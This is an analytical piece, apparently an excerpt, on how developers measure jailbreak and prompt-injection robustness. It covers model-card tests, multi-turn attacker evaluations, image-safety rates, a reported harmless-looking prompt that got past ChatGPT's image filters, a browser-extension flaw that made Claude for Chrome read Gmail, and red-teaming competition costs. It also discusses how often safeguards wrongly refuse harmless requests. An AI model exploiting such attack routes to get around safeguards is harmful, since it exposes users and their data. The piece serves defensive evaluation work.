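A model can also become more resistant to injection without much change in how often it refuses malicious requests from users. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as its most robust so far on an outside injection benchmark, but the model's refusal rates for malicious coding and computer-use requests were comparable to those of other recent Claude models.

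### Jailbreak tests without the product's safeguards

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect the finished product. The tests show how much the model's own training contributes to resisting jailbreaks, but not how often jailbreaks succeed against the system available to users.

One of these tests uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this puts the earlier models at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data, so they help show whether the training carries over to new attacks. In a separate post on Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement may also come from using prompts selected for their success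 against earlier models.

In another test, which is closer to what a determined person would do, the attacker talks to the model, reads its answers and changes approach. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts, and the model passes at a given number only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The scoring also depends on whether an answer could meaningfully help someone do harm, so the test covers output quality as well as success.

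### Image generators

OpenAI tests its image generators as complete systems. Its results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 cover two models, Sunburst and Flare, and the previous version.

| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst showed a third fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference overall or for any topic. Sunburst's highest rate, 2.86%, was for requests about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Its rate for extremism was zero, but judging by the percentages, that set appears to have had only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 8%.

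OpenAI gives no results by number of attempts, so these figures don't show what happens when someone keeps trying. The "blocked" column doesn't separate refusals before generation from blocks on the finished picture. OpenAI writes that its monitor for biological risks has precision and recall comparable to those of its text systems, but gives neither number. It also doesn't report how often Images 2.5 wrongly refuses harmless requests, and every prompt in the test was meant to produce a forbidden picture. By contrast, the Astra card plots safe handling of harmful text requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both.

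In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its text model Claude Fable 5 sometimes catch harmless requests, but estimates that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The share of sessions wrongly interrupted must therefore be below 5%. A similar figure for an image generator would at least give an upper limit on how often ordinary users are wrongly interrupted.

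For image agents, a breakdown by mode would be just as useful. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in standard mode and in the thinking mode that uses tools, but it does not split its results for Images 2.5 by mode. The 2.5 results may also be out of date, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

### Failures that no test set contained

In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard reported that an apparently harmless prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reports that the prompt was a small variation on one people had shared online to make funny images. OpenAI said it had acted after the findings were raised, but according to Malwarebytes, it had apparently not replied to the report Mindgard sent in May.

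A single discovery like this shows that a failure exists, and even a large fixed test can miss that failure. But it gives no success rate, because it doesn't show how many prompts the researchers tried or how often the successful one worked.

Outside researchers also find weaknesses in the software around the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail and calendar. The flaw lay in how the extension accepted commands, so this was neither a jailbreak nor an ordinary prompt injection. A test that only plants instructions on web pages would not have found it, even with thousands of attempts.

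### Hours, prizes and bounties

The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack that took someone a week to invent. Working time is a better measure for human attackers, provided the total includes failed attempts, as it should for queries. The result also depends on skill, so testers should report the attackers' experience and whether they had attacked similar systems before.

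The 2025 competition, whose sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, had a prize pool of $171,800, or about $2.77 per recorded violation and $86 per participant. The $2.77 figure doesn't measure the cost of a jailbreak, because the organisers set the prize pool in advance. Twice as many violations would have halved the figure without making the agents any easier to attack. The count of violations also combines jailbreaks with injections and includes repeated uses of the same attack.

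Participants' unpaid time was probably worth more than the prize pool, but the organisers don't report how much time they spent. If they averaged ten hours each, they would have spent about 20,000 hours in total, or 19 minutes per violation. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth about $1 million, nearly six times the prize pool. Participants also had permission to attack, and they made an average of 900 attempts each. Someone making that many attempts on a commercial product would risk losing their account, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that repeatedly misuse its image tools.

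A bounty is a fixed payment for a particular result, such as a new attack that works on a finished product. It is a better guide to the price of a new attack than a shared prize pool, because reusing an old attack earns nothing. But if nobody claims a bounty, the system may be secure or the payment may be too low to interest the best attackers. Raising the payment until someone succeeds would help show which is true.

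Neither OpenAI's Astra card nor its Images 2.5 card gives a cost in hours or money for the tests described here.

| Test | Success | Output quality | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 competition | Per session and per scenario | Only whether the agent broke a rule | Attempts and prizes |
| GPT-6 Astra, conversational jailbreaks | By number of attempts | Whether the answer could help with harm | Attempts |
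| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan injections | Within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Not reported | Attempts |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture | Not reported | Not reported |

A developer could estimate the cost of jailbreaking a finished product by paying experienced testers an hourly rate to attack it with every safeguard switched on. It would need to publish the hours worked by testers who failed as well as those who succeeded, and have people grade how useful the results were. Repeating the test with the safeguards off would show how many hours of work they add for an attacker.
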